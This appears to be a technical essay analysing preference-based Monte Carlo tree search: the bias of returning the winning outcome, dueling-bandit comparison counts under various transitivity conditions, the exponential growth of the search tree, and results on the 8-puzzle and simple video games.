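A simple model shows how the four rules differ. Suppose every outcome is either good or bad, and a node offers two actions with independent chances of a good outcome. An ideal return policy would return good outcomes as often as the better action produces them, because an agent that reaches the node can choose that action. The next table assumes that the win matrix already contains the true win rates and that the weighted random choice uses them as its odds.

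| Chance that the returned outcome is good | Actions 0.5 and 0.5 | Actions 0.7 and 0.5 | Actions 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Preferred outcome | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Action with the better record | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Weighted random choice | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Completely random choice | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Choosing actions completely at random makes a node with one good and one terrible action look mediocre, although the agent would never have to take the terrible one. The best preference policy avoids this but makes all three nodes look better than they are.

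Returning the outcome of the action with the better record matches the ideal in every column when the matrix is accurate, as the model assumes. It did worse in the experiments. Most nodes in a search tree have few visits, so their records can be badly wrong. After a node's first comparison, the two rules return the same outcome, because the action with the better record is always the one that has just won. But if that action won by luck, the rule based on records may return its outcomes for several visits, even when they are the worse ones.

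### The bias of returning the winner

The return policy's rule biases results upward, though Joppen and colleagues don't discuss this. When both actions have a 50 percent chance of a good outcome, the node returns a bad one only if both outcomes are bad, which happens 25 percent of the time. It therefore returns a good outcome 75 percent of the time, although no way of playing from that node gives the agent more than a 50 percent chance of one.

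This bias can reverse a decision at the parent. Suppose the parent's other action leads to a state with a single legal move, which gives a good outcome 70 percent of the time. That node has no pair to compare, so it returns the outcome unchanged. The parent should prefer this action, because the first action's true rate is only 50 percent. But the bias raises the first action's rate to 75 percent, so the worse action wins 52.5 percent of the duels, counting ties as half. Without the bias, it would win 40 percent.

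The effect grows with depth. If every action at every level has an even chance of a good outcome, 75 percent of the outcomes returned are good after one level of comparisons, about 94 percent after two and 99.6 percent after three. Two equally good actions can therefore look different because the tree is deeper below one of them. An action with two levels of comparisons below it would win about 59 percent of its duels against an action with one. Since RUCB makes frequent winners champion more often, this lead could reinforce itself.

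The general problem is called maximization bias. The largest of several noisy estimates is too high on average, because taking the maximum favors estimates with positive errors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) shows that the bias nearly disappears once the best option is far enough ahead of the rest, and *HAVER* (2024) notes that it can be large when there are few samples or many options. Tree search can also make the opposite error. According to *Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2019), averaging all rewards makes a node look worse than it is, because the average includes the bad moves the search tried, while taking the maximum makes it look better than it is. The paper proposes a formula that gives a value between the average and the maximum, but a planner that gets only comparisons can't use it because it has no numbers to put in.

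The bias is more persistent in PB-MCTS than in a planner that takes the maximum of two averages, because averages become more accurate with more visits. For two actions that each have an even chance of winning, with 100 rollouts each, the larger average exceeds one half by only about 0.03. PB-MCTS picks the better of two single outcomes, and a single outcome stays equally noisy regardless of the number of visits.

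### What self-duels do to the bias

What does reduce the bias is an action dueling itself. The node then plays one rollout and returns its outcome whatever it is, so there is no winner to select. If the better action has a chance p of a good outcome, the other has a chance q, and a share d of visits are self-duels, the share of good outcomes the node returns is

p + (1 − d) · q(1 − p)

The second term is the bias. It falls in proportion as self-duels replace real ones, and it is zero when d = 1.

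For p = 0.7 and q = 0.5, the better action wins 60 percent of its duels. If the observed win rate equals the true one, RUCB's formula gives the number of real duels, and with it the average over all visits so far:

| Visits to the node | Good outcomes returned, α = 0.51 | Good outcomes returned, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 71% | 70% |

With α = 0.51, the first self-duel comes after about 290 visits, and with α = 0.1 after about 36. A low α therefore has an advantage in a tree that it lacks in a single dueling bandit, although it makes the node more likely to settle on the wrong action. Nodes near the bottom of the tree seldom get even 36 visits, so nearly all their comparisons are real duels and their bias remains.

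The error also remains when two actions are equally good, because self-duels begin only once every rival is ruled out, and more data don't help rule out an equally good one. A run of bad luck can still rule one out, more easily when α is low, but otherwise the node keeps comparing the two and returning good outcomes 75 percent of the time. This is harmless at the node itself, where either action will do, but the error affects the node's parent.

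### Luck that can be repeated

How much a lucky rollout matters depends on whether the agent can repeat it. In the 8-puzzle, if random moves lead to a position four moves from the solution, the agent can play the same moves again and reach the same position. Mohr, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2021) base their approach on this in *Single Player Monte-Carlo Tree Search Based on the Plackett-Luce Model*. When moves are deterministic and there is no opponent, a search can return the best path it has seen, whereas in a general MDP it has to look for the action that does best on average. *Unveiling Interesting Insights* (2025) makes a similar distinction between one-player and two-player games, since an extremely good result in a two-player game may depend on the opponent making a mistake.

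In the platform game, by contrast, a jump that succeeds half the time will still fail half the time after a successful rollout. Joppen and Fürnkranz themselves object that MIXMAX, a version of MCTS that mixes the average reward with the highest one seen, may choose a generally deadly action because the character survived it once. The best preference policy is open to the same objection, even though it selects from only two outcomes at a time.

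Even when a lucky result can be repeated, the best result so far is not always a good guide to where to search next. Mohr and colleagues compared two versions of their algorithm, one that ranked moves by the average result of the rollouts below them and one that ranked them by the best result. On a route-planning problem with 30 stops, where travel costs depended on the time of day, ranking by average gave routes that were, on average, 15 percent above the lowest known cost, compared with 71 percent for ranking by best result. On a 15 × 15 board of SameGame, a puzzle about clearing colored pieces, ranking by best result did better, reaching 77 percent of the highest known score compared with 62 percent for ranking by average. The success of the best preference policy in one deterministic puzzle is therefore weak evidence for using it in other problems, particularly those with chance or opponents.

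### Testing it on the 8-puzzle

Joppen and colleagues tested PB-MCTS against heuristic MCTS (H-MCTS), a version of ordinary MCTS that cuts rollouts short and scores the last state with a heuristic. Short rollouts save time. They also reduce noise, because the results of long random rollouts vary widely.

The heuristic estimates the number of moves to the solution. It starts from the Manhattan distance, which adds up how many rows and columns each tile is from its place. To this it adds two moves for every linear conflict, in which two tiles are in the correct row or column but in the wrong order. One of them has to step out of the line to let the other pass and then step back in. The resulting estimate is never higher than the true number of moves, but it can be too low. (The printed formula also seems to count the blank square. The estimate could then be too high, so an implementation should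 leave the blank out.)

PB-MCTS used the same heuristic. The program scored both outcomes and gave the planner only the result of the comparison, which was either that one score was higher or that they were equal. Because the preferences came from numerical scores, they were never circular. The same pair always got the same result, and comparisons didn't count toward the budget. The experiment measures how much worse a planner performs when it is given the order of the values but not their size. It provides no evidence about human judges, or about problems for which nobody can write a scoring function.

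Each algorithm had two settings to tune. The maximum rollout length was 5, 10, 25 or 50 moves, and the exploration constant (C for H-MCTS, α for PB-MCTS) took ten values from 0.1 to 1. The budget ranged from 100 to 5 million forward-model calls per move, in ten steps on a logarithmic scale. Joppen and colleagues ran every combination 100 times, for 40,000 games per algorithm. They stopped a game after 100 moves and counted it as a loss, but did not give the planners this limit.

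Both algorithms had the same number of calls, but H-MCTS uses fewer per iteration, so it could complete more iterations. With rollouts of 10 moves, PB-MCTS needs 46 calls for the iteration traced above, six in the tree and 40 in the rollouts. H-MCTS needs 12 for an iteration of the same depth. With rollouts of 50 moves, the smallest budget is too small for PB-MCTS to complete its first iteration.

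### Results with the best settings

With up to about 1,000 calls per move, both algorithms lost most of their games, though H-MCTS did somewhat better. With more calls, PB-MCTS did as well as H-MCTS or slightly better. Hiding the size of the differences therefore seems to have reduced performance little in this puzzle, even though PB-MCTS completed fewer iterations.

The slight lead is less convincing. For each budget, Joppen and colleagues report the highest win rate among the 40 settings, which tends to overstate the true rate because each estimate is noisy. A win rate near 50 percent has a standard error of 5 percentage points after 100 games. If all 40 settings had a true win rate of 50 percent, the highest observed rate would average about 61 percent. This bias affects both algorithms, but it is larger when many settings are almost equally good. The results of PB-MCTS varied less between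 settings, so part of its lead could come from this bias. A fairer comparison would choose the best settings first and then measure their win rates in new games.

Results at the largest budgets are also weak evidence about planning in harder problems, because the 8-puzzle has just 181,440 solvable positions and 483,840 possible moves between them. A program that systematically tried every move could find the shortest solution with fewer than half a million calls.

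### Results with other settings

Joppen and colleagues also ranked the 40 settings by number of wins, separately for each budget. For PB-MCTS, the setting one fifth of the way down the list won almost as often as the best. For H-MCTS the gap was considerable, with a marked drop at around 200,000 calls per move. They attribute this to H-MCTS getting stuck in local optima with most settings. In the 8-puzzle, a planner often has to move tiles out of their correct places before it can get closer to the solution, and one that relies too heavily on the heuristic won't do this.

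The scale of the rewards is another possible explanation, which the experiment did not test. If the heuristic values are scaled between 0 and 1, moving a tile one square closer to its place changes the reward by only a few hundredths. After 1,000 visits spread evenly over four moves, UCT's bonus is about 0.05 with C = 0.1 but 0.47 with C = 1, which would far outweigh such a difference. A comparison counts as a win whether the difference is large or small, so a small but consistent advantage produces a high win rate, and the choice of α matters less.

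Joppen and colleagues conclude that PB-MCTS copes better with poor settings and with errors in the heuristic when the budget is small. The results support the claim about settings, at least above 1,000 calls. The experiment didn't vary the size of the heuristic's errors, so it can't show how either algorithm responds to them.

With large budgets, H-MCTS did better. With settings other than the best, PB-MCTS improved more slowly than H-MCTS as the number of calls increased. Joppen and colleagues suspect this is because the number of rollouts per iteration grows. Self-duels slow this growth, because a node that follows only one action doesn't double the number of rollouts below it.

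## How many comparisons are needed to rank the actions?

Ordinary MCTS can make a first estimate of ten actions from ten rollouts, whereas PB-MCTS needs 45 duels to compare every pair (n(n − 1)/2 for n actions). Joppen and Fürnkranz attribute this to the algorithm not using transitivity. Even if A has beaten B and B has beaten C, PB-MCTS still has to compare A with C.

However, ten rollouts give MCTS one noisy result per action, while 45 duels give PB-MCTS nine, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. If one result per action is enough, the planner can have each action duel a random rival, which takes ten duels and gives a very rough first estimate of every Borda score. The objection matters only if the planner needs a complete table, which takes all 45 duels.

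### Why RUCB tries almost every pair

With α = 0.51, an action drops out of RUCB's candidates by round 45 only if it loses eight duels in a row to the same rival. Nearly every action therefore becomes champion early on. RUCB gives an untried pair a bound of 2, and few other bounds are as high, so a champion usually meets its untried rivals first. But from round 8 on, a rival that has won its only duel against the champion has a bound above 2, so it gets a rematch before any untried rival gets a duel. Because of these repeats, RUCB takes more than 45 rounds to complete the table.

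It is not guaranteed to complete the table, though. With α = 0.1, the lowest value Joppen and colleagues tried, a single loss removes an action from the candidates until round 13. Two removed actions cannot duel each other while any candidate remains, because the champion must be a candidate. A low α therefore saves comparisons, but one unlucky rollout can temporarily remove the best action from the candidates.

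### If every duel had a fixed result

Suppose for now that a duel between the same two actions always has the same result. If the results are also transitive, the planner can find the best of ten actions in nine duels by comparing the current winner with each new action in turn. No method can use fewer, because each of the other nine actions has to lose at least once.

Ranking all ten actions takes more duels. The planner can insert the actions into a ranking one at a time, comparing each new action with the middle one, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Placing the tenth action among the other nine takes at most four duels, and the whole ranking takes at most 25. Ten actions have 3,628,800 possible orders, and no duel is guaranteed to rule out more than half of those that remain, so no method can guarantee a ranking in fewer than 22 duels. A more elaborate sorting method,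 merge insertion, achieves 22. Ranking n actions takes about n log₂ n duels. The ranking also completes the table, because transitivity gives the result for every pair that wasn't compared.

Without transitivity, the planner can still find a Condorcet winner with few duels by running a knockout tournament and then checking the champion. The knockout takes nine duels. A Condorcet winner beats every other action, so if there is one, it will be the champion. But an action can also win the knockout without facing the actions that would have beaten it, so the champion must then duel every action it has not yet faced. If it loses any of these duels, there is no Condorcet winner.

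The number of duels depends on the bracket. Two preliminary duels reduce ten actions to eight, and the champion then wins three more rounds. It has at most six rivals left to meet, so the total is at most 15 duels. If the winner of each duel instead stayed on to meet the next action, the champion might enter last and have beaten only one rival, and the total could reach 17. *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (Dey, 2016) gives the number for n actions as 2n − ⌊log₂ n⌋ − 2 and cites earlier work for the proof that no method can guarantee fewer.

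Copeland winners, the actions with the most wins, take many more comparisons to find. Dey's proof arranges an odd number of actions in a circle. With nine actions, each beats the next four, so all nine are Copeland winners. Even after comparing every pair but one, the planner can't rule out that the last result will break the pattern, which would give one action five wins and make it the only Copeland winner. The planner therefore can't identify the full set of winners until it has compared every pair. The argument also works for ten actions, if five of them have five wins and the other five have four.

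| Task with ten actions and fixed results | Transitive | Not necessarily transitive |
|---|---|---|
| Find the Condorcet winner, if there is one | 9 | 15 |
| Find all Copeland winners | 9 | 45 |
| Rank all actions (by number of wins) | 22 | 45 |
| Complete the table | 22 | 45 |

Joppen and Fürnkranz write that in a contest of direct duels, such as a sports league, every team has to play every other at least once to identify a winner. This is true of Copeland winners but not of the Condorcet winner, which RUCB searches for. Even Copeland winners take fewer duels to find if the circular preferences involve only a few of the best actions. Dey shows that on the order of n log n duels are enough for n actions when a small group of fixed size beats every action outside it.

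### Close actions need many repeats

Rollouts are random, so the worse action can win a duel. The planner therefore has to repeat the duel, and it needs more repeats when the two actions are closer. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues, 2017) uses a procedure that finds the better action with probability at least 1 − δ after at most about ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) repeats, provided that the better action wins each duel with probability at least ½ + ε.

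| Better action's chance of winning a duel | Repeats for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 47 |
| 0.60 | 185 |
| 0.55 | 738 |
| 0.51 | 18,445 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of repeats. Suppose the better action in every pair wins at least 60 percent of the time, and the planner is allowed a 5 percent chance of making any mistake. By the same formula, it needs about 375 repeats for each of the 45 pairs, or about 16,900 duels in total. Knockout-and-check needs about 4,400 if there is a Condorcet winner. It compares fewer pairs, and only the nine that include the Condorcet winner must be decided correctly, since no other result can eliminate it.

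Two actions can be so close that no realistic number of repeated comparisons will show which is better. Theorems in this area therefore often guarantee only an ε-best action, which no rival beats with probability above ½ + ε. In an ε-ranking, no action beats one ranked above it with probability above ½ + ε.

### Degrees of transitivity

Even when a judge's preferences over outcomes are transitive, actions can beat each other in a circle. Suppose outcomes have grades from 1 to 5. Action A always leads to grade 3. Action B leads to grade 5 with probability 0.4 and otherwise to grade 2. Action C leads to grade 4 with probability 0.6 and otherwise to grade 1. Then A beats B 60 percent of the time, B beats C 64 percent of the time, and C beats A 60 percent of the time. A planner can therefore skip comparisons only by making an assumption about the win probabilities, not just about the judge's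 preferences.

The usual assumptions are forms of stochastic transitivity. In the next table, A beats B with probability 0.7 and B beats C with probability 0.6.

| Condition | What it requires | A's chance of beating C |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | p(A, C) is at least ½ | 0.5 or more |
| Medium stochastic transitivity | p(A, C) is at least the smaller of p(A, B) and p(B, C) | 0.6 or more |
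| Strong stochastic transitivity | p(A, C) is at least the larger of the two | 0.7 or more |
| Stochastic triangle inequality | A's margin over C is at most the sum of the other two margins | 0.8 or less |

A margin here is a win probability minus ½. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies all four conditions and puts A's chance at about 0.78.

The weak condition is enough for a consistent ranking, with a Condorcet winner at the top. The strong condition also requires a higher-ranked action to do at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every third action, so the Condorcet winner is also a Borda winner. The earlier example where the Condorcet and Borda winners differed (X beats Y and Z with probability 0.55, Y beats Z with probability 0.95) satisfies the medium condition but not the strong one.

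Real comparisons may well violate the strong condition. In *Active Ranking without Strong Stochastic Transitivity*, Lou, Jin and colleagues (2022) mention a sports team whose tactics happen to work against one stronger team, and car buyers who judge one pair of cars by their interiors and another by performance. In *Rank Aggregation under Weak Stochastic Transitivity via a Maximum Score Estimator*, Zhang and Chen (2025) give an example with three players. The top player beats the middle one with probability 0.9, and the middle player beats the bottom one with probability 0.9, but the top player beats the bottom one with probability only 0.6. These numbers satisfy only the weak condition and the triangle inequality.

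### What each condition saves

The remaining results come from *Maxing and Ranking with Few Assumptions* (Falahatgar, Hao and colleagues, 2017) and *The Limits of Maxing, Ranking, and Preference Learning* (Falahatgar, Jain and colleagues, 2018). The table shows how the worst-case number of comparisons grows with n when ε and the probability of error are fixed. It leaves out constants and, in the weak case, a possible logarithmic factor.

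| Assumption | Find an ε-best action | Find an ε-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | n² | n² |
| Medium | n | n² |
| Strong | n | n² |
| Strong, with the triangle inequality | n | n log n |
| None, but judged by Borda score | n | n log n |

The weak condition saves so few comparisons because the useful ones can be rare. Lou and colleagues describe a case in which each action clearly beats the one directly below it in the ranking, while all other pairs are almost even. With ten actions, only nine of the 45 pairs are informative, and the planner does not know which nine. A knockout does not help, because the best action has a clear advantage over only one rival. Comparing the knockout's winner with every rival will probably reveal the action just above it, but that action also has one above it, and finding that one means going through the rivals again. With up to n actions to rule out and about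 n rivals to try for each, the total is of order n² comparisons.

The medium condition excludes this case by requiring "beats by at least ε" to be transitive. If A beats B by at least ε and B beats C by at least ε, then A must beat C by at least ε. If the margins were known exactly, the planner could find an ε-best action in one pass. It would keep a favorite and replace it only when a challenger beat it by at least ε. A challenger that failed could not beat a later favorite by ε, because it would then have beaten the earlier one by ε as well. With noisy comparisons, the planner can't be sure whether a margin reaches ε, so a real algorithm has to be more careful.

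Ranking still takes many comparisons under the strong condition. The proof by Falahatgar, Hao and colleagues uses a case in which the top action always beats the bottom one and every other pair is almost exactly even. Nearly any action is then acceptable as the best. But an acceptable ranking has to put the top action ahead of the bottom one, and the only way to identify those two is to find the one informative pair among n(n − 1)/2. The triangle inequality excludes this case because it requires the differences between neighbors in the ranking to add up to at least the difference between top and bottom. With ten actions, at least one pair of neighbors would need a win probability of 0.55 or more.

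The triangle inequality also makes a knockout tournament work with noisy comparisons. Each round halves the number of pairs, so the algorithm of Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues can compare each pair more times in later rounds while the total number of comparisons stays proportional to n. The best action may lose to a slightly worse one in any round, but the inequality ensures that these small differences add up to at most ε.

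Without it, a knockout can fail. Falahatgar, Hao and colleagues simulated ten actions in which the first always beat the last five, while every other pair was almost even. If the first action lost an early match to one of its near equals, one of the last five could win. When the margins in the nearly even pairs were 0.0001, the knockout returned an unacceptable action 26 percent of the time, although its permitted error rate was 10 percent. Comparing the winner with every other action would have exposed the mistake. A method that goes through the actions once, and replaces its favorite only after a fairly clear defeat, never made this mistake.

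Borda scores need no transitivity, because the planner can estimate them by sampling. To rank ten actions by Borda score with ε = 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, the method of Falahatgar, Hao and colleagues puts each action through about 1,200 duels with random rivals. The total of 12,000 duels is modestly fewer than the 16,900 needed to settle every pair. With 100 actions, sampling takes about 166,000 duels and settling every pair takes about 3 million. The sampled scores are approximate, so this result does not conflict with Dey's proof that computing exact win counts can require comparing every pair.

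Estimating the complete table of win probabilities still takes many comparisons under most of these conditions. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that even under the medium condition, a number of entries proportional to n² can vary independently, so comparisons of other pairs can't determine them.

### Avoiding the hardest pairs

The number of comparisons also depends on how hard individual pairs are to compare, which the worst-case table does not show. *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking* (2019) calls two items adjacent if no other item lies between them in the true ranking. To find the exact ranking, an algorithm has to compare every adjacent pair directly, because results from other pairs cannot show which of the two items comes first. Under the strong condition, the item hardest to distinguish from a given item is always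 adjacent to it, so each item's hardest comparison is one the algorithm has to make.

Under the weak condition, an algorithm can use most of its comparisons on a pair it didn't need to compare directly. Lou and colleagues give an example with three items, where the first beats the second and the second beats the third with probability 0.8, but the first beats the third with probability of only about 0.501. Settling the last pair directly takes on the order of a million comparisons. Their algorithm, Probe-Rank, compares many pairs in parallel and gradually increases the number of repeats, so it settles the two easy pairs first and infers the third result by transitivity.

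Probe-Rank starts without information about which items are neighbors, so its bound contains an extra factor of n. It has an advantage over the earlier insertion method only when neighbors are easier to tell apart than the closest pairs overall by a factor of more than about √n. In simulations with 10 to 100 items, it used far fewer comparisons than the insertion method when distant items were the hardest to separate, but more when the strong condition held and the list was long.

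A planner needs only the best action, which it can identify in two ways. It can show that one action beats all the others, or, if it knows that such an action (a Condorcet winner) exists, it can show that each of the others loses to some action. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, prove that an algorithm can do about as well as whichever method needs fewer comparisons, without knowing in advance which one that is.

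Suppose the best of ten actions beats each of the others only 51 percent of the time, and the other nine form a circle in which each beats the next four 70 percent of the time. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the direct proof takes 9/0.01² = 90,000 duels. For the indirect proof, the algorithm has to find, for each of the nine, an opponent that beats it 70 percent of the time. Four of the ten actions do, so the search takes about (10/4)/0.2² ≈ 63 duels, and confirming the result takes another 1/0.2² = 25. The total for all nine is about 800 duels. Duels between losing actions can therefore be the most useful, although RUCB makes little use of them once it has dropped those actions as candidates.

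The indirect proof takes on the order of n² comparisons when each losing action has only one strong opponent, as in the hard case for the weak condition. Saad and colleagues prove lower bounds that match the number of comparisons their algorithm uses, up to logarithmic factors, at least for the worst arrangement of the same kinds of margins. So the n² term is unavoidable when the best action's margins are tiny and the other actions have few strong opponents.

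Even then, the algorithm needs the full level of confidence mainly to confirm what it has found, and can search for opponents with less. Lou and colleagues had conjectured that the whole n² term must be multiplied by log(1/δ), where δ is the permitted probability of error. The new upper bound suggests their conjecture is too pessimistic.

A planner can also save comparisons by accepting some errors in the ranking. Zhang and Chen choose the ranking that agrees with as many observed results as possible, even if many pairs have never been compared. Even under the weak condition, the share of wrongly ordered pairs goes to zero if the margins don't shrink as n grows and the number of comparisons grows faster than n log n. In a simulation with 100 players that violated the strong condition, their method's ranking error was about a fifth of a fitted Bradley–Terry model's. When the Bradley–Terry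 model was correct, their method's error was about 1.7 times the model's. The guarantee is less useful for choosing a move, because a ranking can order nearly every pair correctly and still put the wrong action first.

### What this means at a tree node

Many of the comparisons that Joppen and Fürnkranz describe are avoidable. If there is a Condorcet winner with clear margins, knockout-and-check finds it in a linear number of comparisons without any assumption about the other actions. If the Borda winner is good enough, transitivity isn't needed. Skipping pairs by transitivity is riskier, because checking whether its conditions hold at a node requires the comparisons it was meant to skip. The win probabilities also change as the search below the node improves.

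Whether the saving matters depends on the number of visits. At a root with thousands of visits, the 45 initial duels add little, since it may take 185 duels to separate just two actions with a 60–40 win rate. At a node with 30 visits, there are too few duels to fill the table. Knockout-and-check would fit, but with only two repeats for each pair it compares, far too few to identify the best of ten actions unless the differences are large.

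The 8-puzzle experiment provides almost no evidence on this point. A position has at most four moves, so a complete table needs at most six duels, compared with at most four rollouts for ordinary MCTS.

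## Why does the search tree double at each level, and must it?

In a single iteration, a PB-MCTS node follows two actions, and each node they lead to does the same, so the number of rollouts can double with every level of the tree.

### Counting the calls

Suppose that every path from the root to a newly added node contains n nodes, and that every node follows two different actions. MCTS follows one of these paths and plays one rollout. PB-MCTS visits one node on the top level, two on the next, then four, and so on down to 2ⁿ⁻¹ on the lowest. That makes 2ⁿ − 1 nodes and 2ⁿ⁻¹ trajectories, each with its own rollout. The simulator makes one move to reach each node except the root, so with rollouts of L moves the iteration costs

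(2ⁿ − 2) + L · 2ⁿ⁻¹

forward-model calls. MCTS pays only (n − 1) + L. With rollouts of five moves, the costs are:

| Nodes on a path | Rollouts in PB-MCTS | Calls in PB-MCTS | Calls in MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 26 | 7 |
| 5 | 16 | 110 | 9 |
| 10 | 512 | 3,582 | 14 |

At a depth of ten nodes, a budget of 10,000 calls buys two full iterations of PB-MCTS or about 714 of MCTS.

Early iterations use fewer calls because the tree is still shallow. But each iteration adds at most one level, and if PB-MCTS kept choosing the same pairs, 10,000 calls would be enough for only nine iterations in total. In practice it tries different pairs, which keeps many branches short, so it completes more iterations but builds a shallower tree.

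The return policy limits each node to one comparison per iteration, but the total still grows with the number of nodes making comparisons, reaching 511 in a full ten-node iteration. This hardly matters if a program can compare two states instantly, but a person who needs two minutes for each comparison would take 17 hours.

Few of these comparisons help the planner choose its next move. In MCTS, each rollout updates all nine decisions on its path, so 714 iterations give the root 714 results. Two iterations of PB-MCTS make two comparisons at the root and 512 at the lowest nodes where there is a choice of moves.

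### Less depth where it matters

MCTS saves effort by deepening the tree mainly where results look promising. If each node on the best path sends 80 percent of its visits to the best action, about 13 percent of rollouts are still on that path after nine decisions. A PB-MCTS node that compares two different actions has to follow both, however much better one looks. Of the 512 trajectories in a full ten-node iteration, only one follows the champion at every node, while 252 follow the competitor at four or five of the nine decisions. Joppen and Fürnkranz object that this undermines the "asymmetric growth" that makes MCTS efficient.

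The tree still grows somewhat asymmetrically. With ten actions per node, there are a billion possible paths of nine actions, and PB-MCTS follows 512 of them. The competitor that RUCB picks is also often a good action.

The experiments give mixed evidence on how much the doubling hurts. Joppen and Fürnkranz compared the two algorithms on seven simple video games, using the best of 36 settings for each game and budget. Both always won two of the games. In the other five, MCTS won 62.5 percent of the time on average with 250 calls per move, and PB-MCTS won 36.5 percent. With 10,000 calls, MCTS won 88.5 percent and PB-MCTS 83.5 percent. The gap narrowed, though one might expect it to widen as the tree gets deeper if the doubling were the main problem. Part of the reason is that MCTS had reached 100 percent in two of the five games and could not improve further. PB-MCTS may also suffer most when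 it has too few iterations to compare the actions at the root. With 250 calls and five-move rollouts, it can complete at most 20 iterations without self-duels, and five actions already form ten pairs. In the 8-puzzle, by contrast, PB-MCTS fell behind at large budgets unless it had the best settings.

### Ten rollouts would be enough

Learning at every node of the current best path strictly requires only one alternative outcome per decision, although Joppen and Fürnkranz write that PB-MCTS needs a binary subtree to do it. A path of ten nodes has nine decisions. A planner could follow one main path and, at each decision, try one other action and follow a single trajectory from it without branching again. That takes ten rollouts and 104 calls instead of 512 rollouts and 3,582 calls, and the number of calls grows with the square of the depth.

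The search tree doubles at each level because PB-MCTS learns at every node on the alternative paths as well as on the main path. A version that learned only on the main path would avoid the doubling, but it would have less information about moves it rarely puts on that path and might underrate them. It would also need a different return policy. If nodes on the main path still returned the better of two outcomes, that path would have an unfair advantage over alternatives that had only one try, so each node would have to pass up the main outcome whether it won or lost. Neither paper on PB-MCTS tests such a version, so its effect on playing strength is unknown.

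### What self-duels save

Joppen and colleagues point to self-duels as a way to limit the growth, since each one halves the number of rollouts below its node. If a share d of the visits to every node are self-duels, each node follows 2 − d actions on average, and an iteration has (2 − d)ⁿ⁻¹ rollouts on average. For ten nodes and five-move rollouts, this gives:

| Share of self-duels | Average rollouts | Average calls |
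|---|---|---|
| 0% | 512 | 3,582 |
| 50% | 38 | 305 |
| 90% | 2.4 | 27 |
| 100% | 1 | 14 |

Even a moderate share of self-duels saves many rollouts, and the saving is largest near the root, where visits accumulate fastest. But most nodes get too few visits to reach their first self-duel, and the nodes that reach one save rollouts by making fewer comparisons.

### Reusing old outcomes

A planner can avoid the second rollout by storing at each node the end state of the last rollout that passed through it. The judge then compares the next end state with the stored one. Every iteration follows a single path, as in MCTS, so 10,000 calls again allow about 714 iterations at a depth of ten nodes. O-MCTS, the ordinal planner of Joppen and Fürnkranz, also stores outcomes, but as grades, which it can compare without a judge. A planner with a pairwise judge has to store whole states and have the judge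 compare each pair. At up to nine comparisons per iteration, 714 iterations take up to about 6,400 comparisons, against 1,022 for the two full iterations of PB-MCTS. The extra comparisons are worthwhile if simulation takes a lot of computation and judging takes little, but not if the judge is a person.

Stored outcomes also go out of date. The search may have recorded an old outcome before it found the good moves below an action, so a new outcome can win simply because it is newer. Keeping one outcome for many comparisons would be worse, since a single lucky rollout could then win repeatedly. MultiSBM avoids this by replacing the stored outcome every round, but Joppen and Fürnkranz tested it only on a single bandit problem, not in a tree.

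### The pruning that never appeared

In 2018 Joppen and colleagues wrote that they were working on ways to prune the binary subtree without changing the feedback at each node. Inspired by alpha-beta search, the standard method in chess programs, they hoped pruning would remove the exponential growth "to some degree".

Joppen and Fürnkranz do not appear to have finished this work. In the 2019 version of *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, they still list the exponential growth as one of two main disadvantages, and they report no pruning there or in 2021. *Publications of Tobias Joppen sorted by journal and type*, a list from the Knowledge Engineering Group at TU Darmstadt, has no paper on pruning either, but it ends in 2018.

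The goal may not have been achievable, because alpha-beta search depends on having an opponent and the 8-puzzle has none. Suppose White in a chess game has found a move that keeps the game even, and then looks at a second move that lets Black win the queen. White can reject the second move without examining Black's other replies, because Black will choose that reply or a better one. In the 8-puzzle, the best preference policy passes the better outcome up at every level, so each side of the root ends up with the best of 256 outcomes. Any rollout that the search skipped might have produced that outcome, unless that side had already reached the solution, which nothing can beat. Each rollout is also compared with another at the node directly above it, so skipping one changes the feedback there.

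### Why chess needs only an order

In a deterministic two-player game, a planner that searches all moves to a fixed depth needs only a ranking of the positions it reaches. It uses the minimax rule, which picks the move whose worst consequence is best. Suppose one move allows replies that lead to positions worth 3 or 9, and another allows replies that lead to positions worth 5 or 6. The worst cases are 3 and 5, so minimax picks the second move. Replacing 3, 5, 6 and 9 with 1, 50, 60 and 61 preserves the order, so minimax still picks the second move. A planner that averaged would switch from the first move to the second, because the averages change from 6 and 5.5 to 31 and 55. In a game with dice, the planner has to average over the possible rolls, so it needs the sizes of the values as well as their order.

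Comparisons don't enlarge a search that already examines several moves at each node, because it already has other positions to compare. Its tree still grows exponentially with depth, but it would with numerical evaluations too. The tree in PB-MCTS doubles at each level because a comparison needs a second outcome, and MCTS normally samples one path at a time.

The same reasoning applies to the 8-puzzle, where moves have no random effects. A planner could keep the best end position found so far and compare each new one with it, using one comparison per rollout. Mohr and colleagues found that the best result so far can be a poor guide to where to look next, so the planner might still search in the wrong places.

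### Tesauro's backgammon network

Programs learned to choose moves by comparison long before PB-MCTS. *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* (Tesauro, 1989) trained neural networks to compare two backgammon positions. The training data came from 400 games in which Tesauro played both sides. For each turn, the networks learned to rank the position after the chosen move above the position after any other legal move.

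Tesauro raised two objections to the idea. With n legal moves, a program might need on the order of n² comparisons, and the resulting preferences might be circular. Going through the list once and keeping the best move so far solves the first problem. To solve the second, Tesauro divided the network into two mirror-image halves. Each half reduces one position to a single number, and the network compares the two numbers. Its preferences are therefore always transitive, and swapping the positions exactly reverses them. The network thus contains an ordinary evaluation function, which it learned without anyone supplying a score.

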